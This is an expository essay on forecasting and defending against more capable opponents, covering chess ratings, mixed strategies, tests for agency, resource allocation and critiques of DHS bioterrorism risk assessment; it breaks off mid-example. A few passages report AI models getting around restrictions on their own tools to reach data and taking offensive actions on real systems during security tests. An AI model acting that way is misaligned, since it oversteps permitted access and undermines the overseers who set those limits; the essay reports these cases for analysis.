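# How to forecast and defend against agents more capable than oneself

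## The problem of an opponent who reasons better than you

Forecasting a more capable agent means estimating what an opponent will do when it is better than the forecaster at the task in question. The problem arises in chess, war, computer security and the control of artificial intelligence. It differs from ordinary risk assessment, such as preparing a town for floods, because the opponent can look for weak points in the defence. The town's engineers can use a century of water levels to work out how often the river passes a given height, and build the levee to match. Their estimate may be wrong because the record is short or the climate is shifting, but more data and better models will make it more accurate.

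A club chess player preparing for a game against an engine can study openings and replay the engine's old games, but she cannot predict exactly what it will play. If she could do so in every position, she could play the same moves herself and get the engine's results against anyone. She doesn't get those results, so her predictions must be wrong in many positions. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), makes this argument about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People who write a program that plays better than they do give up the ability to predict its exact moves unaided.

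The argument does not apply when the engine has only one legal reply or a queen to recapture, because a club player can predict those moves as reliably as anyone. It also does not apply to games simple enough for perfect play, such as noughts and crosses, where a competent child can match any machine. A reader's comment under the Arbital entry raises a stronger objection, that Deep Blue only follows instructions, so a person could in principle work through them with pencil and paper and predict every move. That is true, but the calculation would take impossibly long, so the player could not finish it in time to use the answer. A second engine could give her the answer in time, which is one reason why access to strong tools matters so much to a defender. Even without one, she knows who will win, and Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* takes its title from this combination of doubt about the moves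 and confidence about the result.

### Agents, hazards and what lies between

An agent chooses its actions to reach goals, and changes them when circumstances change, including the defences against it. Burglars and chess engines are both agents. The definition does not require feelings, because an agent can be dangerous without them. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) considered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and added that machines might be able to feel pain after all.

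An impersonal hazard, such as a flood, an earthquake or a bolt that shears, is a source of harm that pursues no goal and does not respond to forecasts or defences. An adaptive process also has no goals or foresight, but it changes under pressure. For example, a population of bacteria exposed to an antibiotic can change until the drug stops working.

Vernor Vinge (1993) points out in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that natural selection has to test its variants in the world, while people can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. An adaptive process leaves failed attempts that a defender, such as a doctor, can count. But an agent can discard its bad plans before acting on any of them, so the first attempt anyone sees may be the one that works.

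A forecast is a statement of what will happen, by when, and with what probability. "The engine will win" and "the engine will open with the queen's pawn" are both forecasts, but the club player should be much more confident in the first. The defender is whoever stands to lose and has to choose the protection, such as a chess player, a town council or a company's security team.

### Better at what?

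A capability gap is the difference in skill between two agents at a stated kind of task. The term means little without the task, which people often leave out. In Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a novice facing a top chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. The program is far better than the novice at chess but has no advantage at moving physical objects. A defender with some say over which task decides the contest can therefore try to steer it toward one where the gap is smaller. Arbital also notes that an AI system less competent than people overall could still surprise them by searching a part of the problem that they handle badly.

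A more capable opponent may have an advantage in reasoning, speed, information or number of options. Vinge's essay uses two thought experiments to separate speed from reasoning. In the first, you are locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do, so one minute for them is nearly two years for you. Vinge had little doubt that over a period of years you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. He called a mind that is merely faster than ours weakly superhuman. In the second, a dog's mind is sped up. It could live through a thousand years of experience and perhaps still never have the kind of idea that people have. Vinge thought a strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours as ours differs from a dog's, in the kinds of ideas it could have.

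The dog example makes it plausible that speed does not produce every kind of skill, but it leaves open how much speed would help a mind that starts at the human level. Chess suggests that it may help quite a lot. Good (1965) observed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that many ideas which take imagination in an amateur are routine for a master, and that a large part of imagination in chess can be reduced to routine. A machine that only calculates quickly might therefore look imaginative, even to its programmer, and an opponent losing to it would find it hard to tell the difference.

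Good also gave an example of a gap in information. A machine could sometimes beat a grandmaster with only a stored opening trap, which he called "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game so that memorised openings would be useless. The shuffle tests whether an opponent reasons better or only has more stored knowledge, because changing the setting removes much of a lead based on stored knowledge but not one based on better reasoning.

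An attacker with many options, such as a thief who can try a thousand doors, does not need to be cleverer than the defender. Having many people or machines also helps, since they can divide the doors among themselves. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a collective of smaller intellects as especially good at tasks that split into parts its members can do at the same time.

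### Putting a number on the gap

Chess players have had a number for the capability gap for decades. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised a rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the score to expect between them. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If *d* is one player's lead in rating points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

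*Some comments on the Rating system*, from the International Chess Federation (FIDE), gives this formula as a close approximation to the table FIDE actually uses. A player with no rating lead has an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 400 points raises it to 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 raises it to 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Every 400 points multiplies the ratio between the stronger player's expected score and the weaker player's by ten. The second 400 points therefore add only about 0.08 to the stronger player's expected score, but they cut the weaker player's from about 9 points in a hundred games to about 1.

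An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it is not quite the same as the chance of winning. A score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. A draw may be as good as a win for a defender who only needs to survive.

The formula fits real games fairly well in the range where there are plenty of them. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports 836 games between players exactly 400 points apart, in which the favourites scored 88.2%. The formula gives 91%, and the official table in FIDE's rating regulations (2023) gives 92%, so the underdogs did somewhat better than predicted.

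The number becomes doubtful far outside that range. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine that runs on ordinary processors, has an estimated rating of 3650 on one list of engines, and the highest rating any person has reached on FIDE's list is 2882. A rating only compares players within the pool that produced it, and engines earn theirs mostly against other engines, so the difference of 768 points doesn't measure how much stronger Stockfish is. The problem is worse outside chess and a few other games, because nobody has played the thousands of games needed to calculate a rating.

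### Games in which one side's gain is the other's loss

Chess is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to bargain over. Both players also see the whole board. In many other contests, the two sides choose without seeing each other's choice, and a player may do best to choose at random. Suppose a guard can watch one of two equally valuable gates each night, and a thief can try one. If the guard follows a pattern, a thief who works it out will get in every time, and a cleverer thief will work it out sooner. If the guard tosses a fair coin each evening, he stops half of the attempts on average, however clever the thief is, because the thief cannot predict the toss. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, a rule that gives each option a probability and then draws one at random. The guard's success rate depends on there being only two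 ways in, and a thief who knows of a tunnel can avoid him altogether. Most real conflicts are also not strictly zero-sum. Two armies can both lose, which gives them a reason to make a deal.

### Where the question came from

Good had already noticed in 1962 that programs for proving elementary theorems sometimes found better proofs than their programmers would have thought of. His example was a machine's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which compared the triangle with its mirror image without drawing any extra lines. In a note to the same essay, Good recalled having suggested earlier that people would tend to credit a machine with judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision.

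Three years later Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He was willing to speculate about how the first ultraintelligent machine would work, but he wrote only "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" about the later ones, which ultraintelligent machines would design. He also added a condition that people have quoted ever since: the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

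Vinge had the same difficulty when writing fiction. After "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence, the obvious sequel was about the first amplified human, but he never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that, as quoted by Arbital, began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can spend a month on what a character thinks of in a second, and can rig the plot so that the character's plan works, but neither trick supplies an idea that the author is unable to have. Vinge later told the science-fiction magazine Strange Horizons that writers often get around this by keeping superhuman minds offstage or constraining them, so that the story can still be about human-size characters, but a defender cannot count on an opponent being absent or constrained.

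The chess engine argument shows only that the weaker player can't predict the engine's sequence of moves. It leaves open what else the player might know, so it doesn't support the conclusion Vinge drew from it, that the world will pass beyond human understanding after a certain point.

Risk analysts had spent decades estimating how often reactors and other engineered systems fail. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments wanted similar estimates for terrorism. Some analysts used the same methods, but others objected that a terrorist, unlike a failing valve, can look at the defences and pick another target.

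The question is pressing in late 2026 because AI systems are proving theorems that experts could not. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof by computer the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). But written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), and mathematicians will need a long time to understand the proof.

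### The order of work

A defender first has to determine whether there is an opponent at all. Methods for dealing with natural hazards such as floods are better understood and need fewer resources, so the defender should keep using them if the threat is only bad luck. If there is an opponent, the defender has to predict what can be predicted, which will mostly be the opponent's aims and the results it can bring about. The defender then has to estimate how much more capable the opponent is, and how much of a head start, or how many extra people or resources, would make up for the difference. The evidence behind all of these estimates has to be examined separately, because a capable opponent may have arranged for the defender to find it.

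Which defence to choose depends on how much the defender has learned about the opponent. If she knows a good deal about its aims and beliefs, she can model its decisions and prepare for the most likely attacks. If she doesn't, she needs protection that holds whatever the opponent does, or checks that are easier to carry out than to cheat. Other strong AI systems may do some of that checking, though it is then unclear who would check them. Computer networks are the place to test these methods in practice, because attackers there may find the flaws before the owners do.

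## Deciding whether a threat is an agent, an adaptive process or chance

Suppose a warehouse loses a few boxes of stock every month. The clerks may be miscounting, or someone may be stealing, and the monthly totals could look the same either way. The manager may therefore be unable to find the cause by collecting more totals. She can learn more by changing something and seeing whether the losses change in response.

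### Three tests

The manager can begin by protecting one target and watching whether the threat moves. If she locks up the most expensive goods and the losses shift to the next most expensive, theft becomes a more likely explanation, because there is no reason for a clerk's mistakes to follow the price. Movement towards things that are valuable and badly protected is much better evidence of an agent than movement alone. A levee on one bank of a river can push a flood onto the other bank, but the water goes where the ground is low, regardless of what stands there.

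An agent may also keep pursuing a target that has become better defended. A thief who wants one particular painting will not steal something else instead. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models an attacker who can respond to a stronger defence by putting more effort into the same target.

The next question is whether the threat responds to published forecasts. A hurricane takes the same path whether or not its forecast is broadcast. But if the police announce which streets they expect burglars to visit, burglars who hear the forecast can make it wrong by going elsewhere. The defender also has to allow for reactions on her own side, since people who hear a hurricane warning board up their windows, which reduces the damage without changing the hurricane. To test for a response from burglars, she could make many forecasts, publish a random half of them, and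 compare how often burglars turn up on the predicted streets in each half.

People can also make a forecast come true by acting on it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the standard example of a bank whose customers believe it is about to fail. They withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. So if a system responds to forecasts, that shows there are agents somewhere in it, but not that any of them wants the outcome.

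The last test is whether the threat reaches the same result by another route when the defender blocks one. A thief who finds the back door locked may try a window, while a miscount stops once the manager corrects the form that caused it. Water also gets round a dam, but only by flowing downhill at every step. An agent can temporarily move away from its goal, for example by taking a job at the warehouse to get a key.

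Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a small language model that had to move through a grid of squares to a goal. When a locked door stood in the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Pursuit of the goal can't explain that, because the key no longer opened anything. In less artificial settings, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions, including limits on its own tools, to access data.

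A threat that fails this test may still be an agent. As Arghal and colleagues note, a system may miss a goal because it lacks the ability to reach it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) notes that outside constraints can also stop a system from doing what it otherwise could.

### The intentional stance

The tests rely on the assumption that it makes sense to speak of a threat's goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to decide when it does. We can predict what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics, which Dennett called taking the physical stance. When we take the intentional stance, we instead treat the thing as having beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. Dennett held that the intentional stance is justified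 wherever it helps with prediction, so we don't first need to know whether the thing has an inner life.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Physics explains a falling stone better than "it wants to reach the ground", which does not account for the shape of the stone's path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. The intentional stance, which treats a system as having goals, works much better for a game-playing computer. The paper's example is the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal, even though the network only reacts to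 the current position.

This means that whether something is an agent depends partly on the observer. An engineer with the wiring diagram has little need to think about the thermostat's goals. But a defender facing a more capable opponent can't work through its mechanism in time, as with Deep Blue, so the intentional stance may be the only one she can use.

Explanations based on goals are easy to overuse. Any behaviour fits some goal if the goal can be "to do exactly what it did", so the defender needs a way to penalise explanations that would have fitted any behaviour.

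### Putting a number on agency

Orseau and colleagues turned the two stances into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that gives an output for each input, and an agent by a goal and a rate of mistakes. The observer lists the possible devices and the possible goals, and works out how probable each list makes the behaviour. If *D* is the average probability over the devices, *G* is the average over the agents, and the observer thinks the two kinds equally likely at the start, then

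probability of an agent = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

A long list of devices is penalised because each device gets only a small share of the weight. One test of the method used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The candidate agents each wanted to reach one of the balloons, while the candidate devices could react only to the square ahead and their own last move. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by about 940 to one. It also strongly favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so the method can recognise an agent that is not very good at its task.

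The result depends heavily on the lists. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An agent was by far the better explanation of these moves if the observer allowed for changes of goal, but a device was if she assumed a fixed goal. The method gave a probability of 0.92 that a triangle moving at random was a device, even though neither explanation fitted well, because it has no "neither" option. It only compares how well the listed explanations predict, so a defender who has left the opponent's real goal off the list may mistake the opponent for a machine.

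MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. Their example is a mouse that finds cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always reaches the cheese and one that always avoids it both score 0.69, the maximum, because the cheese's position predicts their moves equally well. In a larger grid, a perfect player's score for a given goal fell as the goal became easier to reach, so success at an easy goal is weak evidence that an agent was pursuing it.

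This measure also has practical limits. The investigator has to try out different ways of behaving in the same surroundings, so passive observation isn't enough. A low score may mean only that she measured the wrong thing. For example, tracking the mouse's distance from the cheese will teach her little if the mouse is looking for a nest.

### Drug resistance and markets

Bacteria can survive an antibiotic by breaking it down, pumping it out of the cell, or changing the part of the cell that it attacks. Cells differ by chance, the drug kills the susceptible ones, and the survivors multiply. No bacterium plans this, although it looks like the persistence of an agent. A published forecast of resistance may change what doctors prescribe, but it has no direct effect on the bacteria.

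Doctors can exploit evolution's lack of foresight by giving two drugs together. Suppose one cell in a hundred million resists drug A, and one in a hundred million resists drug B. An infection of a billion cells then contains about ten that resist A. If doctors use A alone, those ten can grow into a new population, and if doctors later switch to B, the few cells that resist B can do the same. If doctors give both drugs together, and the two kinds of resistance arise independently, only one cell in 10^16 resists both, so the infection almost certainly contains none. The calculation fails if a single change defeats both drugs, such as a pump that expels both. It could also fail against an opponent with foresight, who could have prepared for B before it arrived.

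Markets are a different kind of intermediate case, because they are made of agents. Each trader has goals and can plan, but the price they produce together has no goals of its own. Markets also respond strongly to forecasts, and Jedlička points out that economic models can help to bring about what they describe. In a bank run, most depositors only want to keep their savings. A government guarantee removes their reason to hurry, without anyone having to catch an enemy. If a speculator started the rumour to profit from the bank's fall, the bank also has an opponent to deal with separately.

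### Accident, strategy and drift in AI systems

Harm from AI can also come from several of these sources, and the usual terms don't always distinguish them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "accidental" for harm that nobody intended, including harm from a system that does its task very well. A designer who hears "accident" may prepare for random breakdowns. But if the system is good at its task and her safeguards are in its way, she should expect it to look for a way around them.

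Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of AI failure is random. They gave models the same questions at least 30 times each. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer has a systematic error, or bias, while one whose wrong answers scatter has a random error, or variance. The two add up to the total:

error = bias² + variance

In models from 2025, the random share of errors grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one model family, the random share fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. The paper predicts that future failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. Random errors are easier to reduce, because running the system several times and combining the answers removes many of them. But the random share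 can rise while the total number of errors falls. A high random share also doesn't show that a system has no goal, since a burglar can fumble most locks at random while still trying to break in.

In 2026, some of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, through a mix of accident and agent-like behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, an ordinary human mistake that a better checklist might have prevented. The models' behaviour after that was more like an agent's. Anthropic later found that they had kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, though in some cases they tried to stop. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a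 simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. The company found no attempt to hide evidence. Strategic harm in the full sense would involve a system that has an aim its makers don't share and takes their countermeasures into account.

AI could also do harm without any system intending to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work. As AI replaces that work, firms that insist on close human oversight may lose to firms that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. People lose their influence as each firm and ministry follows its own incentives, even though nobody set out to take it.

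This drift could look like an agent under the test of blocked routes. If a government protected jobs by law, firms that gain from automation could use their profits to get the law changed. A defender who looked for a culprit would not find one, and making each AI system do what its owner wants would not help, because the owners are under the same pressure. Kulveit and colleagues' proposals include required human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue. They expect such limits to be stopgaps, because firms would have reason to evade them and a country that adopted them on its own could fall behind.

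Jedlička objects that the scenario leaves out organised opposition. People who expected to lose their influence would react, and their reaction might stop the forecast from coming true. His historical examples make resistance plausible, but they do not show that it would be strong enough or come in time.

One AI system may therefore need several defenses. A bank that uses AI to approve loans can catch random errors by running each application more than once. It also needs barriers that hold against a capable system in case the AI pursues the wrong goal. If every bank is handing such decisions to AI because its rivals do, only rules for the whole industry will help.

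### How the answer changes the defence

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) shows how to divide a fixed budget among sites when each unit of spending reduces the damage by a fixed amount. The defender should concentrate the money where it does the most good if the threat is chance, but spread it to lower the loss at the most vulnerable site if the threat is a strategic opponent.

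Suppose three sites would lose 100, 60 and 40 if hit, and exactly one will be hit. If the hit is random, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The defender has 60 units to spend, and each unit removes one unit of loss at the site where she spends it. A unit spent on the second site lowers the expected loss by 0.5, compared with 0.2 and 0.3 at the others, so she should spend all 60 there. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 32.

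An attacker who sees this will hit the site that could still lose 100. To guard against him, the defender first spends 40 units to reduce that loss to 60, the same as at the middle site. She then splits the remaining 20 equally between those two sites, leaving losses of 50, 50 and 40. The table also includes a third plan, which divides the money in proportion to what each site could lose.

| Spending at the three sites | Expected loss against chance | Loss against an attacker who picks the worst site |
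|---|---|---|
| 0, 60, 0 | 32 | 100 |
| 50, 10, 0 | 47 | 50 |
| 30, 18, 12 | 43.4 | 70 |

The proportional plan is not the best response to either threat, though it may look like a fair compromise. Golany and colleagues note that proportional division is common in practice and that neither of their solutions matches it.

The attacker in this example always makes one attack of fixed strength. Zhuang and Bier let him choose how hard to try. In one version of their model, the probability of damage is

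*a* / (10(*a* + *d* + *c*))

where *a* is the attacker's effort, *d* is the spending on defence and *c* is the security the target had to begin with. Take *c* = 1 and a target worth 500 to the attacker, with each unit of effort costing him 1. With no spending on defence, his best effort is about 6.1 and the probability of damage is 8.6%. If the defender spends 11.5, he doubles his effort to 12.5, and the probability falls to 5%. Had she assumed that his effort would stay the same, she would have expected 3.3%. Beyond that point more defence makes him try less, and at 49 he gives up. If the target is worth less than 40 to him, extra defence never makes him try harder.

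The defence helps at every level of spending here, but at first it helps less than a calculation for floods would suggest. This also affects how much a government should spend on flood defence, since both share a budget. Zhuang and Bier offer the model for general insight, not for setting real budgets, because its quantities are hard to estimate.

### When the defender is unsure

In the three-site example, a defender who prepares for chance and meets an attacker loses 100 when she could have lost 50. If she prepares for an attacker and meets chance, her expected loss is 47 when it could have been 32. The first mistake raises her expected loss by 50 and the second by 15. If *q* is the probability that the threat is strategic, the concentrated plan has an expected loss of 32 + 68*q* and the spread plan 47 + 3*q*. These are equal when *q* is 15/65, or about 23%. Above that, she should spread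 the money, even if chance is still more likely.

Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, made the same kind of comparison for 47 American urban areas, using estimates of property loss and a budget of $675 million. Their attacker is strategic with some probability, and otherwise strikes according to fixed odds that ignore the defences. In their main results, planning for a strategic attacker was the better policy when the probability of a non-strategic one was below 73%, and in some versions it was never worse. When they varied the budget, the threshold stayed above 58%, though they acknowledge that it can drop below 50% in extreme cases. Their non-strategic attacker mostly targets the most valuable cities, which a plan against a strategic attacker protects anyway, and this helps explain why planning for the wrong kind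 of attacker added so little to the losses. It could add more if the non-strategic attacker struck small towns at random.

A further danger of mistaking an agent for chance is that the agent can exploit the mistake. The US government's bioterrorism assessment ran this risk by treating terrorists' choices as chance events. A capable opponent may also encourage the mistake by making sabotage look like a breakdown.

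Seeing intention where there is none does harm besides wasting money. A warehouse manager who dismisses an honest clerk will keep losing boxes to the faulty form, and constant suspicion does harm of its own. She might start by assuming that theft and miscounting are equally likely. If her losses resemble those of the three sites, she should protect the goods as if there were a thief while she runs the tests. A town on a river can be nearly certain that nobody is directing the water, so it should build its levees where they prevent the most damage.

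## Why risk estimates made for accidents fail against agents

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates risk by assigning probabilities to chains of events. Engineers developed it for systems such as nuclear reactors, where serious accidents happen too rarely to estimate the risk by counting them. Suppose a cooling pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and its backup then fails once in 50. The chance of losing both is 1/100 × 1/50, or one in 5,000. An engineer can calculate this from records of how each pump behaves, even if no reactor has ever lost both.

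Larger assessments use an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could go more than one way. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path, multiplies the result by the harm at the end of the path, and adds these products across all paths to get the expected harm.

In 2004 a presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess the threat from biological weapons regularly, and DHS finished its first assessment in 2006. The Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, did the work under contract. Its slides, released by DHS (2008), described going from estimating the risk of reactor accidents to estimating the risk of bioterrorism as "in general straightforward".

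### An event tree with terrorists in it

The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The council published its review as *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). Its chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes the event tree, which followed an attack through 17 stages. In five of them, the authorities had a chance to stop or detect the attack. The terrorists decided the other twelve, such as which target to attack and which of 28 pathogens and toxins to use. Experts estimated a probability for every branch, so the calculation treated a terrorist's choice of target like a pump's failure to start.

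This can greatly change the result. The tree allowed for 8 kinds of target, 28 pathogens and toxins, and 9 ways of spreading them, which makes 2,016 combinations. Suppose one combination would kill 100,000 people and each of the others would kill 100. An attacker who picks one at random would kill about 150 people on average. An attacker who knows which is worst and wants to kill as many people as possible would kill 100,000. Experts would not treat every combination as equally likely, but any probability they give to the other 2,015 lowers the estimate below 100,000.

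The National Research Council committee concluded that the probability of an intelligent adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts should get it by working out what would best serve the terrorists' aims, given the defences the terrorists can see. The committee showed that the assessment didn't do this. If scientists discovered that a pathogen was much deadlier than they had thought, the assessment's estimate of deaths from an attack would rise, but the probability that terrorists would choose that pathogen would stay where the experts had put it.

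The tree also assumed that after one successful attack, terrorists would have the same chance of success in each later one. The committee objected that every probability in the tree would change after a first attack, as American precautions did after September 2001. The formula for repeated attacks was also wrong. If each attack has a 90% chance of success, the expected number of attacks before the authorities stop one is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, but the formula gave 1.25.

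DHS (2008) admitted this error in its reply, but pointed out that it had not affected the results, because the assessment reported only each pathogen's share of the total risk. Reporting only shares is another weakness, however. As the committee noted, a defence that cut deaths from every pathogen by two-thirds would leave all the shares unchanged, so the results could not show whether that defence was worth buying.

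The committee recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it. Five of its members explained why in Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. If experts had used the same method before September 2001, they would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to airliners as weapons. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. The example does not prove much by itself, because a small product can be a reasonable estimate for a rare event. The method's mistake was to treat the target and the weapon as chance events when the planners had chosen them to achieve an aim.

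### What the department got right

A draft of the chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* stated that the assessment "does not consider intelligent adversaries". The department replied that its experts had considered the terrorists' aims when they estimated the probabilities, and one committee member had accepted at a 2007 meeting that experts could do this. The final version makes the more defensible claim that the assessment did not model intelligent adversaries properly. An expert can allow for an opponent's intelligence in a single number, but that number will not change when the opponent sees a new defence.

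DHS had a better argument against the committee's alternatives, some of which assume that terrorists choose whatever attack will do the most damage. Terrorists would have to know how much damage each attack would do, which even the US government could not always predict with its own models. The department argued that analysts should use the consequences terrorists expect, which are even harder to find out. In the example with 2,016 combinations, an attacker with no idea which would do the most damage may do little better than chance.

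The committee accepted that its approach would overstate the risk, and considered that prudent. The department may have been closer to the truth about the terrorist groups of 2006. But the department's argument depends on the attacker being worse than the defender at predicting the results of an attack, so it gets weaker as the attacker becomes more capable. The committee's assumption is safer against an opponent who can model an attack better than the government can.

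The department also commissioned Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, a professor of engineering, to poll seven risk experts, and published the results with its reply. Five agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees are useful for terrorism. The other two had reservations about using them alone. One of these was Vicki Bier, whose model with Jun Zhuang lets an attacker respond to defence by trying harder. The poll shows that the profession had not rejected the method, but it is not evidence that the 2006 assessment was sound, because the experts were not necessarily familiar with it.

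### The case for treating terrorism like other risks

Any probability depends on what the person estimating it knows. Someone who has seen dark clouds will give rain a higher probability than someone in a windowless office, and both estimates can be reasonable. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) used this point in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* to defend the department's approach. Steven Bennett had managed the 2006 assessment. The paper argues that analysts can estimate the probability of an attack given today's defences and what they know of terrorists' aims and abilities, and should estimate it again when the defences change. These conditions are harder to spell out than those for a reactor, but Ezell and colleagues saw "no fundamental difference" between the two.

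They also supported a formula that was common in homeland security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. If an attack has a 1% chance of happening and a 50% chance of succeeding, and would kill 10,000 people, the risk is 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 50 expected deaths.

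Ezell and colleagues' best argument for putting numbers on threats is that without them, people can agree on the wording of an estimate while disagreeing about the risk. In 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the State Department took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the phrase, what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

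The example shows that numbers express a judgement more clearly, but not that the judgement is sound. Ezell and colleagues recognised that terrorists may adapt, and noted that equipment to protect airliners from shoulder-fired missiles could deter terrorists from using such missiles at all. But a defender often can't tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, so the researchers suggested showing decision-makers the old estimate beside the new one.

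### Forecasts that change what they predict

Gerald Brown and Tony Cox, who had both served on the committee, replied to this defence in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They begin with a self-defeating forecast, one that becomes false because the agent it concerns learns of it and acts on it. The defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker sees the list. He avoids the top two, because she may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard. He carries out the third. Whichever attack is ranked first will therefore never happen, and better experts would not help her. If she knew his rule, she could still predict his choice by privately expecting the third attack on whatever list he had seen.

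A different attacker might have little idea which attack would work and trust the defender's analysis more than his own. If he always carries out the attack she ranks as most likely to succeed, her forecast is self-fulfilling. Brown and Cox point out that she could have ranked the attacks with a random number generator and been just as accurate. The same list could therefore be right about this attacker and wrong about the previous one.

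In both cases the attacker has to learn what is on the list, and the department's assessment was secret. Secrecy gives only partial protection, because an attacker can infer some of the forecast from the defences it leads to. The National Research Council committee assumed that large investments in defence would necessarily be visible.

An attacker can also make the estimate wrong without knowing the forecast, by choosing when to strike. Suppose a site has a guard on half of all days, and an attack has a 10% chance of success when he is there and a 90% chance when he is not. The site's vulnerability averages 50% over all days, but an attacker who watches the site and waits for the guard's day off will succeed 90% of the time. A pump failure, by contrast, is not timed for a day when the backup is out of service. Brown and Cox make the general point that "given that it occurs" leaves out the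 attacker's reason for attacking on that day. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, had already criticised the formula for ignoring such connections between its terms.

### When the attacker can do research

Brown and Cox's main example doesn't depend on a leak. An attacker can carry out plan A or plan B, but not both. Both sides know that A has a 30% chance of success and B has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people if the defender did nothing. She can prepare heavily for one plan, which would cut the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, which would cut the deaths from either to 200,000. Her preparations don't change the chances of success, and the attacker cares only about succeeding.

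On these figures he will choose B, so the defender should put everything into B. But suppose he can first find out for certain whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that the answer is yes, in which case he uses B. Otherwise he turns to A, which still has a 30% chance of success. The lives she can expect to save are then:

- defending only B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- defending both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

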